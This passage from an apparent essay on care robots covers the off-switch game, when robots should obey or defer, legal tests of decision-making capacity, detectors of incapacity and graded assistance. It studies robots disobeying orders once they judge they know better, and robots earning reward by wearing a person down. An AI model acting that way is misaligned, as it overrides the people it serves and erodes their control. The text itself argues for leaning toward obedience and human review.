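Asking can also be a nuisance. If each question bothers the woman by half a point, deferring is worth only 3.1 − 4.2*e*, and the robot asks only if *e* is below about 0.02. If each question bothers her by more than 0.6 points, the robot never asks. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for sending messages. But a woman who complains about constant questions probably wants the robot to leave her alone, and under this calculation it would lift her without asking. For anything that involves touching her, the designer should let the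 robot choose only between asking and doing nothing.

### Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game covers one decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a long series of orders. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot knows only her orders, from which it estimates her preferences. The researchers compare it with a robot that always obeys, using two measures:

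- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- The *autonomy advantage* is how much more value, on average, the person gets than if the robot had followed the order.

If the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot that learns from the person's orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person always gives the best possible order. But the learning robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage, and it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen itself. People who give worse orders benefit more from a learning robot in the long run, though it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

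If this were applied directly to care, the people with the poorest judgment would have the least obedient robots. That might serve their preferences well, but the measure of value doesn't include disobeying them as a harm in itself. A robot that got a woman to bed by ten each night, as she would have wished, but never did what she said would count as a complete success.

Milli and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than their theorem suggests, because a real robot's model of a person will be wrong somewhere. The worst mistake is to leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot describes drinks only by how much alcohol they contain, and the woman can have no sherry, one glass or two. Under this model, two glasses are best if she likes alcohol and none is best if she dislikes it. No weight on alcohol makes one glass the best choice, so a robot that acts on its estimate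 would never pour the single glass she asked for.

In their simulations, with ten options at each step and ten features that mattered to the person, a robot that was missing some of those features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few. Hadfield-Menell adds that a robot with missing features would keep making some wrong choices indefinitely, even if it watched the person for another year.

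A wrong estimate of how erratic she is can do less damage. It changes what the theoretically best robot does, but it doesn't affect a robot that simply picks the preferences under which her orders would be most probable (the *maximum likelihood* estimate). Such a robot also follows her first order as long as some set of preferences could explain it.

This suggests a way for the robot to detect that it is missing features. It obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checks after each order whether it would have followed it had it been the first. If it often would not have, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

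A care robot could spend its first weeks the same way, with exceptions for orders such as the one to drop someone from a balcony. It could also list the requests it couldn't explain, so that the woman could go through them with whoever set it up. All these results come from proofs and simulations, not from trials with people in care. But the advice to err towards obedience is easier to trust than the theorem, because it doesn't require a correct model of her.

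### People who can't rank their options

The erring person in Wängberg and colleagues' model picks the worse option whenever she errs, even if one is far better than the other. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive and use *bounded rationality* instead, meaning that people choose sensibly within the limits of their time and attention. They tend to confuse options of similar value but rarely ones that are far apart. The robot learns from comparisons the person has made, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The paper proves when deferring is best:

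| | Robot certain of her preferences | Robot uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She always chooses what is best for her | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain it is and how often she errs |

The researchers then simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot received 30 slightly unreliable comparisons. They tried four ways of estimating preferences. Three kept track of how uncertain the estimate was, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth kept only a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network does, and robots using it never deferred. If a robot concludes "she wants to go to bed" without attaching a probability, it has no reason to ask her. A hospital buying robots could check whether they track uncertainty before looking at anything more complicated.

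The paper also proves that the person has no reason to lie to a robot whose only aim is to satisfy her preferences, at least when slips don't distort her choices. Marie, the woman with leg ulcers in the ACCOMPANY focus groups, told her nurse that she was moving more than she was. The theorem suggests she may have done this because she doesn't think the nurse and the robot are working towards what she wants. If people mislead a care robot, it may be serving somebody else's goals.

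Some options are hard to compare because they are good in different ways. A woman might tell the robot on Monday that she wants to stay in her own home and on Tuesday that she would rather live near her daughter. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. In the off-switch game this raises *e*, so the robot defers less. The robot would then be most inclined to overrule her on her hardest decisions, where her say matters most.

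They propose letting preferences be *incomplete*, so that "I can't say which is better" is a possible answer instead of a mistake. The robot should offer that answer and remember it if she gives it. If she can't choose between two similar cardigans, the robot can pick one, but if she can't decide about the move to her daughter's, it should leave things as they are until she has decided, and perhaps ask whether she wants to talk to someone.

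### Habits and addictions

Suppose Emma, the alcoholic in the Robohub poll, orders a drink every evening for three months. A program that learns from her choices will estimate a probability close to 1 that she wants to drink. The usual model treats mistakes as random, so they cancel out over time, but a craving biases her choice in the same direction every evening. Asking her when she orders doesn't help much either, because the craving also affects her answer.

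Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err in this random way, and point to work by Owain Evans and others that models people who have false beliefs or make plans they later abandon. Such models could represent Emma better. But her ninety orders for brandy are consistent both with loving brandy and with wishing she could stop. If a designer assumes that she wishes she could stop, the designer will interpret every order as a symptom rather than a preference.

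The robot needs evidence other than her evening orders for brandy. It could ask her one morning whether she is happy with how much she drinks, and whether she wants it to do anything about that in the evening. If she says she wants to cut down and asks it to offer something else first, the robot is following her instruction when it does so. If she says she enjoys her brandy and knows what it does to her, the robot has no reason to doubt that her evening order is a choice.

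The company's choice of metric also matters. Hadfield-Menell notes that recommendation systems designed to maximize engagement have promoted addictive content, and sees this as software pursuing a narrow goal effectively. A robot whose maker scored it on requests fulfilled per day would have an incentive to keep Emma ordering.

### People who can't show what they want

If a woman can't leave her bed, a program that learned only from what she does for herself would have no evidence that she likes anything in the cupboard. People in her position depend on being asked what they want, but some of them can't speak.

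Others can choose well but have trouble communicating their choice. Suppose the woman in the armchair answers by pressing a green or a red button, and a tremor makes her hit the wrong one 20% of the time. The robot measures an error rate of *e* = 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.14, and stops asking her. It has mistaken her tremor for poor judgment, which the remark about disabled adults should prevent. If the robot asked three times and went with the majority, the error rate would fall to about 10% and asking would be worthwhile again. Giving her larger buttons would annoy her less than asking three times.

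With advanced dementia, a person's choices may become inconsistent. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, describes a method in which people guide a robot by choosing actions that reveal their preferences. The researchers note that the method fails when someone's choices are close to random, because the choices no longer distinguish one preference from another. Observing more of them won't help, so the robot has to rely on what the person said earlier, on people who know her, and on simpler signs of comfort or distress. It should treat all of these as weaker evidence than a choice, though someone who can't rank two meals can still refuse food by turning her head away from the spoon.

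### Wishes that change with illness

Many of these models assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the robot learns them, but illness can change them in a day. Suppose that after a year of evenings the robot is 99% sure that the woman wants to go to bed at ten. She then comes home from hospital with a cracked rib that makes lying flat painful, and when the robot offers to help her to bed, she says no. If the robot assumes that she answers wrongly 5% of the time, it will still calculate an 84% probability that she wants to go to bed, and treat her refusal as a mistake.

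If the robot had lowered its confidence to 60% when she came home, the same "no" would have brought the probability down to about 7%. So the robot should become less sure after a hospital stay, a new drug, a fall or a death in the family, and resume questions it had stopped asking. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that an assistant stay uncertain about the person's condition as well as her preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preference to differ from one round to the next, which suits someone who has good days and bad days.

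A robot that can track changing wishes still has to know which ones to follow. For example, a man who was a strict vegetarian for fifty years may develop dementia and happily reach for his neighbour's sausages. An assistance game would have the robot satisfy "his preferences", but that doesn't specify whether those are the ones he held for fifty years or the ones he has now. Deciding which count is another moral judgment, and it depends partly on whether he can still make the decision. It is kindest to ask him before he falls ill which preferences the robot should follow.

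### Preferences the robot has shaped

The robot's behavior affects the choices it observes. If it brings tea within a minute but takes ten to find the sherry, or asks "are you sure?" only about the sherry, the woman it cares for may settle for tea. After six months, its records will suggest that she prefers tea. A robot that assumes her preferences are fixed would treat this as something it had discovered about her, although its own behavior had helped cause it.

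Rewarding the robot for satisfying her preferences also creates an incentive problem, because it can earn the reward either by bringing her better drinks or by making her easier to please. If a program tries many ways of behaving and keeps those after which she complains least, it may keep some that work by wearing her down, even if nobody intended this.

Carers change people's tastes too, often for the better. A woman who agreed to a short walk only because the robot kept suggesting it may come to love the walk. A reasonable test is whether she knows about the influence and would accept it. The suggestions clearly pass if she has told the robot, "Keep suggesting the walk, even if I grumble." Bringing her sherry slowly so that she wants it less fails the test, because it works only as long as she doesn't notice.

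An early record helps here, as it does with changes in staff norms, because someone can compare what she chose in the first weeks with what she chooses later. Differences aren't proof, since she may have changed her mind. The robot could also put both drinks on the tray now and then, equally close to her hand and without comment. A visitor could ask her what she has given up asking for, which won't appear in the record of her requests.

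## Judging whether a refusal is a competent choice

After a year, the robot may know that the 82-year-old woman nearly always takes her evening tablet. If she refuses it tonight, that record can't show whether she has changed her mind or is too confused to decide. Nurses, doctors and judges facing the same problem ask whether the person has decision-making capacity. If she does, they must normally respect her refusal of treatment, even if it harms her. Wrongly crediting someone with capacity and wrongly denying it are both serious moral failures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*.

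### The legal test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before trying all practicable ways of helping her decide. Capacity is therefore different from the error rate in the off-switch game, since someone who often chooses badly can still have capacity.

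Capacity applies to one decision at one time. The woman might be able to choose her supper but not to weigh up stopping an anti-seizure drug. An infection might leave her unable to make the decision about the drug tonight but able again on Thursday. Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers temporary problems as well as permanent ones. It also rules out a finding of incapacity based merely on someone's age or appearance.

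Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can make a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision.

| She must be able to | With the anti-seizure tablet | How she might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the relevant information | She knows that the tablet prevents seizures | She still takes it for a sleeping pill after a simple explanation |
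| Retain it | She remembers the explanation while she decides | She has lost the beginning before the robot reaches the end |
| Use or weigh it | She sets the risk of a seizure against feeling drowsy | She can repeat the risk, but a delusion convinces her that nothing can hurt her |
| Communicate her decision | She says no, shakes her head or presses a button | She has no way of signalling an answer |

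The information relevant to a decision includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. The person meets the requirement to understand this information if she understands an explanation in simple language or pictures. She needs to retain it only briefly. If she refuses at eight and has forgotten the conversation by nine, she may still have had capacity at eight, so a robot that quizzed her at nine would be testing something the law doesn't require.

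Philosophers and clinicians often use a slightly different list: choice, understanding, reasoning and *appreciation*, which means believing that the information applies to oneself. A woman with epilepsy might understand the facts about it but not appreciate them, because her dementia leaves her certain that she has never had a seizure.

Professionals must take into account the official guidance, the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007), but court decisions have overtaken parts of it. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) list the main errors in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*. The most important for a robot is that the Code tells assessors to ask first whether the person has an impairment of the mind or brain. In 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed that they should first ask whether she can make the decision, and consider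 impairment only if she can't. A robot that started from a diagnosis of dementia in her records could treat every refusal as a symptom.

Ruck Keene and colleagues cite a 2020 judgment that nobody may use the presumption of capacity to avoid an assessment when there is good reason for doubt. If the woman calls the robot by her late husband's name and says the tablet is a button from his coat, the robot shouldn't accept her refusal just because the law presumes capacity. But if she declines to answer its questions, that is weak evidence that she lacks capacity. The three barristers advise against saying that someone is "refusing to be assessed", because the problem may lie with the assessor, which seems especially likely when a robot is asking the questions at bedtime.

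### Does a riskier refusal require more capacity?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a person needs more decision-making ability to make a riskier choice. An English judge took a similar view in a case about refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that took a position on this sliding scale, 22 of which supported it. Supporters say it matches how people judge competence in everyday life and balances a person's freedom against her welfare. Some add that honouring a confused refusal does more harm when more is at stake.

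Suppose an assessor scores the woman's ability at 6 out of 10. On a sliding scale, she might need 3 to refuse vitamin D and 8 to refuse the anti-seizure drug, so she could refuse only the vitamin. Taking the anti-seizure drug is the safer choice, so she might need only 3 to accept it. She would then have the capacity to accept the drug but not to refuse it.

Mark Wicclair, the most persistent critic of the sliding scale, finds this unacceptable because accepting and refusing are two answers to one question. He also warns that assessors who favour paternalism may set the standard "arbitrarily and unattainably high". In his view, the scale seems right to people because risky decisions are often more complicated. To refuse the anti-seizure drug competently, the woman has to understand that one missed dose is usually harmless but several could be dangerous. That is harder to grasp than what she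 needs to know to refuse vitamin D, regardless of the risk.

In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, Govert den Hartogh defends the asymmetry by comparing decisions to sums. Someone who gets a sum right can evidently do it, whereas a wrong answer is some evidence that she can't. The comparison works only where people can clearly identify the right decision. Perhaps they can in the case of a third missed dose of an anti-seizure drug, but many refusals are disputed because people value the outcomes differently.

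Under the main alternative, the required ability stays the same, but the assessor needs stronger evidence of it when the risk is higher. Twelve of the publications supported only this version. Suppose the required score is always 5. An assessor might accept the woman's score of 6 after a short chat if she refuses vitamin D, but want a second conversation and a check for infection if she refuses the anti-seizure drug. If the second conversation confirms the 6, her refusal stands. On the sliding scale, a 6 would still be too low for her to refuse that drug, however certain the assessor was of her score.

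Some psychiatrists adjust the threshold for capacity according to the risk. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. If the new estimate made the difference, she had lost the right to choose her own meals because other people had overestimated the risk of choking.

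This is a good reason to prefer the evidence version for a robot, whose estimate of the harm *D* will often be wrong. If the robot exaggerated *D*, the woman could lose her right to refuse under a sliding scale, but under a fixed standard she would usually only face an extra conversation. The stakes should determine how carefully someone checks her capacity, but not who has to prove what. Courts applying the Act decide every question of capacity on the balance of probabilities, which means deciding whether the person more likely than not lacks it. Requiring near-certain proof of capacity for dangerous refusals would reverse the presumption that people have it.

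### Supporting the decision instead of testing it

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to provide the support people need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention went further, saying that governments should not remove anyone's right to decide because of an assessment of mental ability. The committee also said that when nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

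This approach is called *supported decision-making*. The Act also requires support, but lets someone else decide if the support fails. Supporters of the committee's view point out that a man without a diagnosis can refuse medicine for a foolish reason and nobody examines him. The hardest case for them is delirium. If a man pulls out his drip because he thinks it is a snake, following his will at that moment could kill him. They can reply that his lifelong wish to live is better evidence of his will than what he does while delirious. But then someone else is choosing which of his wishes to follow, much as a decision-maker under the Act would.

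A robot is well placed to support her decision by explaining the tablet in short sentences, showing her the box, repeating itself without impatience and waiting until she has rested. But the evidence that such aids work is mixed. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, randomly chose half of 30 patients to see a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the medicine in its packaging during an explanation. These patients did not score significantly better than the rest in an interview about the decision, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Understanding was also high to begin with, averaging 5.1 out of 6 across all the patients.

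Support can turn into pressure. NICE, the body that issues guidance for health and social care in England, warns that a person's chosen supporter may be exercising undue influence. The robot has a similar conflict of interest if its maker scores it on how many tablets people take. It should therefore explain the drug's drawbacks as well as its benefits, and a nurse should be able to check what it said.

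Some restrictions are too controlling to count as support. Ruck Keene and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which the judge considered decisions that someone could make competently only under continuous and effectively compulsory restrictions. The judge held that such decisions lack the self-determination that capacity involves. If a woman "chooses" safe meals only because the robot locks all other food away, the robot is controlling her diet and shouldn't describe this as helping her decide.

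### What should guide care when capacity is absent

If the woman is found to lack capacity, somebody else makes the decision, but her refusal still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who lack capacity often have strong desires, and that carers should at least consider them because a person's well-being depends on what she cares about. Forcing treatment on her may fail if she won't cooperate, and may destroy trust that her carers will need later.

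The clearest guide is an *advance decision*. Under sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult who has capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and covers the situation, it binds doctors as if she had made it that day. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can't use an advance decision to demand a treatment.

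Most people have made no advance decision about whether to take a particular tablet. Without one, the decision-maker can ask what the person would have chosen, an approach known as *substituted judgment*. This respects the person's values but depends on how well others know them, and a daughter may sincerely mistake her own wishes for her mother's.

The Act uses *best interests* instead, but in practice the two approaches overlap, because best interests covers more than what is medically best. Section 4 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the purpose of the test is to look at matters from her point of view. The decision-maker must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity. For example, if a fever has confused her, the vitamin D can wait until the fever passes.

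These guides conflict when someone with dementia wants something she used to reject. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

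In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music or a good meal, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. Margo can still enjoy her days but can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Dworkin concluded that her earlier view should prevail, so doctors should respect the document and withhold the antibiotics.

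Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them. They may expect misery and turn out to be content. Someone with cancer can revise her plans as she learns what the illness is like, but Margo has lost the ability to revise hers. Dresser also doubted that most people care about the shape of their whole lives as much as Dworkin assumed. On this view, doctors should treat Margo, who is enjoying her life now.

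English law is closer to Dworkin's view, because a valid advance decision is binding. But an advance decision lapses if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Dresser's supporters would want courts to interpret this exception broadly.

Agnieszka Jaworska, another philosopher, takes a position between them. Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's can still value things even though they can't work out how to get them. As long as that is true, carers should, within reason, help them pursue what they value now. This suits a robot, since much of its job is to help achieve goals that someone else has chosen.

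The same dispute arises in everyday care when the man who was a vegetarian for fifty years reaches for sausages. Dworkin's argument supports offering him something else, while Dresser's supports letting him eat them. If he has left no instructions, the robot could try to avoid the conflict by serving him a vegetarian meal he likes before the sausages appear. It shouldn't take food out of his hand to enforce a principle he no longer remembers. A conflict like Margo's should go to doctors and, if they or the family disagree, to a court.

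### What a robot could measure

Researchers most often assess the capacity to make medical decisions with an interview called the MacCAT-T. The examiner describes the person's illness and the possible treatments, then asks questions about them. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* reports that the interview takes 15 to 20 minutes and needs a trained examiner. It has no validated pass mark. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* notes that it also relies heavily on verbal recall, which may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. A talking robot could ask similar questions, but few people would tolerate answering them every evening.

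A robot could more easily look for signs that often accompany incapacity, including signs in the person's speech. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviewed 54 studies of software that tries to detect mild cognitive impairment, a cognitive decline greater than normal ageing, from how people talk. In the pooled results, the software detected 80% of people with the impairment (its *sensitivity*) and correctly identified 77% of people without it as unimpaired (its *specificity*).

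Accuracy can drop when conditions differ from those of the original test. *SpeechDETECT* reports on a speech model whose score can be read as the chance that the model ranks a random impaired person above a random unimpaired one, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 80% on the dataset used to train it, but 70% on short, more varied recordings. Speech in a kitchen with the television on would probably be even harder for it to assess.

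Impaired memory or speech is also different from incapacity. Vossberg and colleagues compared their 30 patients with 30 healthy people. The patients scored lower on understanding (5.1 against 5.5 out of 6), but the groups did not differ significantly in appreciation, reasoning or expressing a choice. Patients who could name more animals in a minute tended to score higher on understanding (a correlation of 0.61), but their animal-naming scores were not clearly linked to the other three abilities. A robot that judged refusals by such a test would miss most of what capacity involves.

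Delirium, a sudden and fluctuating state of confusion, may be a better target because the person's behaviour changes visibly. *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults* (Mendu, Tesh and colleagues, 2026) analysed eye, face and limb movements in 109 short videos of 50 hospital patients. The best model had an average sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78%. Only 20 of the videos showed a patient with delirium, so these figures are rough. A home robot would have an advantage over a hospital camera because it could compare the woman's behaviour tonight with her behaviour last week.

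The robot could also check her consistency by asking again in different words. If she refuses twice and gives the same reason, she probably has a settled preference. A changed answer is harder to interpret, since she may have misheard, been persuaded or reconsidered.

Two studies from 2026 tried to predict judgments about capacity itself. In *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026) used hospital records such as vital signs, arrival by ambulance and the main complaint. They set the system to flag at most 15% of patients for a clinician to look at again. Its specificity was 95.3%, but its sensitivity was only 27.6%, so it missed almost three quarters of the people it was meant to flag.

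Nobody had tested these patients' capacity at the bedside, so three clinicians judged it from the records. They could agree on a definite answer for only 708 of 2,000 patients, and the researchers tested the system only on patients from this group. The clinicians also relied on some of the same information as the software, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

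*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on summaries of 234 Turkish court cases and compared their answers with those of a medical board. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship for mental disorder would have matched it in 65.8%.

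The models were least accurate, at about 30%, on 27 cases in which the board had recommended guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness, a measure that depends on the person's own request. They usually recommended full guardianship for mental disorder instead. The summaries didn't state whether the person had made a request, so the models lacked a decisive fact. Asking them again wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they repeated at least 94% of their answers a month later. Newer models may reason better, but a robot that has a person's diagnosis but no record of their wishes would lack the same kind of information.

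### A thousand refusals

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a robot company records 1,000 refusals, and the person lacks capacity in 100 of them. If its detector is right 90% of the time, both for people who have capacity and for people who lack it, it will correctly flag 90 refusals and wrongly flag another 90. These figures are invented, and the detector is better than most of those above.

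| | Lacks capacity | Has capacity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a robot uses a detector to flag people who lack the capacity to refuse care. Among 1,000 people, 900 have capacity and 100 don't, and the detector is right about 90% of each group. It would flag 180 people, 90 of whom have capacity. If the robot overrode everyone flagged, half of its overrides would be wrongful, because people with capacity outnumber those without it nine to one.

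The next table applies the published accuracy figures to 1,000 people, assuming that 100 of them have the condition each system looks for.

| System | Looks for | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlin and colleagues | Signs of incapacity | 28 | 42 | 72 | 40% |
| Jafari and colleagues (pooled) | Mild cognitive impairment | 80 | 207 | 20 | 28% |
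| Mendu and colleagues | Delirium | 71 | 198 | 29 | 26% |

In the hospital study, 84% of the flags were correct. But the reviewers judged that 47% of the patients in that test lacked capacity, a far higher share than one would expect among people refusing tablets at home.

The share of correct flags therefore depends on when the robot uses the detector. If only 20 of the 1,000 people lacked capacity, the invented detector would flag 18 of them and 98 competent people, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. If the robot used it only after a specific reason for doubt, such as the woman mistaking the tablet for a button, perhaps half of the people it assessed would lack capacity, and then 90% of the flags would be correct. This is a practical argument for the legal rule to presume capacity and assess it when there is good reason for doubt.

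A second check also helps, but only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. An equally accurate test with unrelated errors would flag 81 of the 90 people who lack capacity and 9 of the 90 who have it, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same software again wouldn't achieve this, because if it misclassified a stroke survivor's slurred speech as confusion the first time, it will probably do so again. A person who talks to her is a much more independent check.

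In the invented example, a flag alone leaves the robot 50% sure that the woman lacks capacity, which falls just short of even the balance of probabilities. The case for overriding her is weaker still, because a person who lacks capacity can be better off if others respect her refusal. If that were true of 4 in 10 people without capacity, the probability that deferring is a mistake, *p*, would be only 30%.

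So a flag can justify finding out more. The robot can check whether she is wearing her hearing aid, explain the tablet again more simply and ask what she thinks it is for. If the tablet is vitamin D, the robot should then accept her refusal. If it is the anti-seizure drug and she still seems confused, the robot should ask a human to assess her. If the confusion is sudden, it should ask for that assessment quickly, whichever tablet she refused, because delirium can be a sign of an infection or another illness that needs treatment.

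A flag doesn't justify hiding the tablet in her food, holding her or turning off the television. She may lack capacity even when the detector raises no flag, because it misses 10 of the 100 people who lack capacity. If she refuses the anti-seizure drug for a third evening, the robot should still contact a nurse or doctor, even if her speech sounds normal.

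## Carrying out the decision: reminding, persuading, calling someone

Once the robot has some idea whether the woman's refusal is a competent choice, it has to respond. When a person and a carer disagree, the carer usually asks a question, explains something, waits an hour or fetches a colleague, rather than giving in at once or using force. A robot can do all of these, but each burdens the person in some way, so the robot also needs to know when to stop.

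### Seven steps and their limits

| Step | What it costs her | When the robot should stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask why | Some privacy, and having to justify herself | After one question, if she would rather not answer |
| Give information | Time, and perhaps hearing what she already knows | Once she understands it, or says she has heard it before |
| Ask again later | An interruption and some pressure | At the limit she agreed to, or when it is too late to take the dose |
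| Offer a choice | Very little, if she can choose none of the options | When she chooses none of them |
| Persuade | More pressure, and a sense that someone is managing her | After one honest attempt |
| Decline to help | Whatever she asked for, if she can't get it herself | When she insists, unless serious harm is likely or others are at risk |
| Call someone | Privacy, and sometimes control over what happens next | When a human has taken over |

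The steps run roughly from the least intrusive to the most, but the robot shouldn't always take every step in order. For vitamin D, it can stop after the first. If the woman is suddenly confused, it should go almost straight to the last. The robot can decline to help only when she asks for something, such as the sherry.

The robot should first ask why she is refusing, because the answer often determines what would help. If the tablet sticks in her throat, a pharmacist may be able to supply a liquid. If it makes her groggy, she needs to talk to whoever prescribed it, and a lecture about seizures wouldn't address the problem.

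It is harder to say how often the robot may ask again. Survey respondents accepted repeated requests, but people can give in because they are tired of being asked. Suppose a woman doesn't want to take her tablet, and each time the robot asks, there is a 20% chance that she gives in. After five requests, there is a 67% chance that she has swallowed it without changing her mind, and the robot would record a success. The HRI Value Compass' *Agency* page warns that small, repeated pressure can weaken a person's ability to decide, and notes that people worry about "bossy" robots. The best protection is probably a limit that the person sets in advance, such as one repeat an hour later.

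Carers often offer a choice between two ways of doing the same thing, such as taking a tablet with water or with yoghurt. This helps someone whose only objection is to the water. But if the robot doesn't also offer "not tonight", it is disguising an instruction as a choice. It should suggest only ways of taking the tablet that a pharmacist has approved, because food can change how some medicines work.

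### Giving only as much help as she needs

People sometimes refuse a task because they can't manage it. A woman who won't fill her weekly pill box may have lost track of which tablet goes where, in which case she needs help more than persuasion. Occupational therapists, who help people keep or regain everyday skills, use a manual with nine levels of assistance, from encouragement at level 1 to doing everything for the person at level 9.

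Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, describe a small Nao robot that uses the first four levels while someone sorts pills into a grid of days and times. They stopped at level 4 because level 5 can involve touching the person. Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019), in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, describe a later version and give examples of what it says:

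| Level | Kind of help | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Encouragement | "Check the grid carefully." |
| 2 | A hint that something is wrong | "The pills for Tuesday do not look correct." |
| 3 | A direct instruction | "Green pills are taken with breakfast." |
| 4 | An instruction with a gesture | It points at the misplaced pill and explains the mistake. |

The robot compares the grid with the correct layout and counts four seconds without a change as a hesitation. It keeps a running estimate of how much help the person needs and usually gives the level of help just above that estimate. The estimate then rises to that level, and each correct action afterwards lowers it by 0.1.

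Suppose the estimate is 1.5 when a woman puts a blue pill on the wrong day. The robot gives a level 2 hint, and the estimate rises to 2.0. She moves the pill to another wrong day, so the robot gives a level 3 instruction and the estimate rises to 3.0. She then fixes the mistake, and the estimate falls to 2.9. She would need ten more correct actions before the robot went back to level 2 hints. This quick rise and slow fall worked best in testing, but a minute of mistakes can make the robot more directive for the rest of the session.

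In the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), Wilson and Tickle-Degnen propose a formula for how the help affects the person's autonomy:

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) / *c*

Here *c* is the largest possible gap between need and assistance, and a score of 1 means that the help leaves her autonomy intact. If *c* is 4 and she needs level 3 help but gets level 1, the score is 0.5. If she needs level 1 and gets level 3, it is also 0.5. Too little help lowers the score as much as too much help does, which makes sense because someone who is stuck isn't in control either. The printed rule for choosing an action omits the absolute value bars around the gap. Without them, the robot would always give as much help as it can, so programmers should restore them.

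Twenty students gave the robot an average rating of 3.67 out of 5, but ten people with Parkinson's disease gave it 2.60. Seven of the ten wanted more help. Some found its speech too fast, and it couldn't repeat itself. The ten rated their feeling of responsibility for the task at 3.8 but their feeling of control at only 2.5. Wilson and colleagues partly blame their decision to minimize help in order to maximize autonomy. The two tests differed slightly, and the people with Parkinson's were also comparing the robot with routines that already worked for them, but testing only students would still have made the robot seem ready.

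The method suits someone who wants to finish the task, but it doesn't account for someone who is unwilling, because "need" measures only difficulty. If each refusal raised the estimate of need, the robot would become more directive every time she said no.

The robot must also decide when to offer help. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) proposes judging this from the person's speech and gaze. The robot should leave someone alone while they are working steadily. A person who looks back and forth between the robot and the pills probably wants confirmation, and one who asks a question wants an answer. But the robot can misread a glance, and some people would rather not have a machine watching them for signs of trouble. Wilson cites a project on a guide robot whose designers, some of them visually impaired, rejected having it approach anyone who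 seemed to need guidance. They wanted to decide for themselves when to call it.

### Sharing control of a machine that moves

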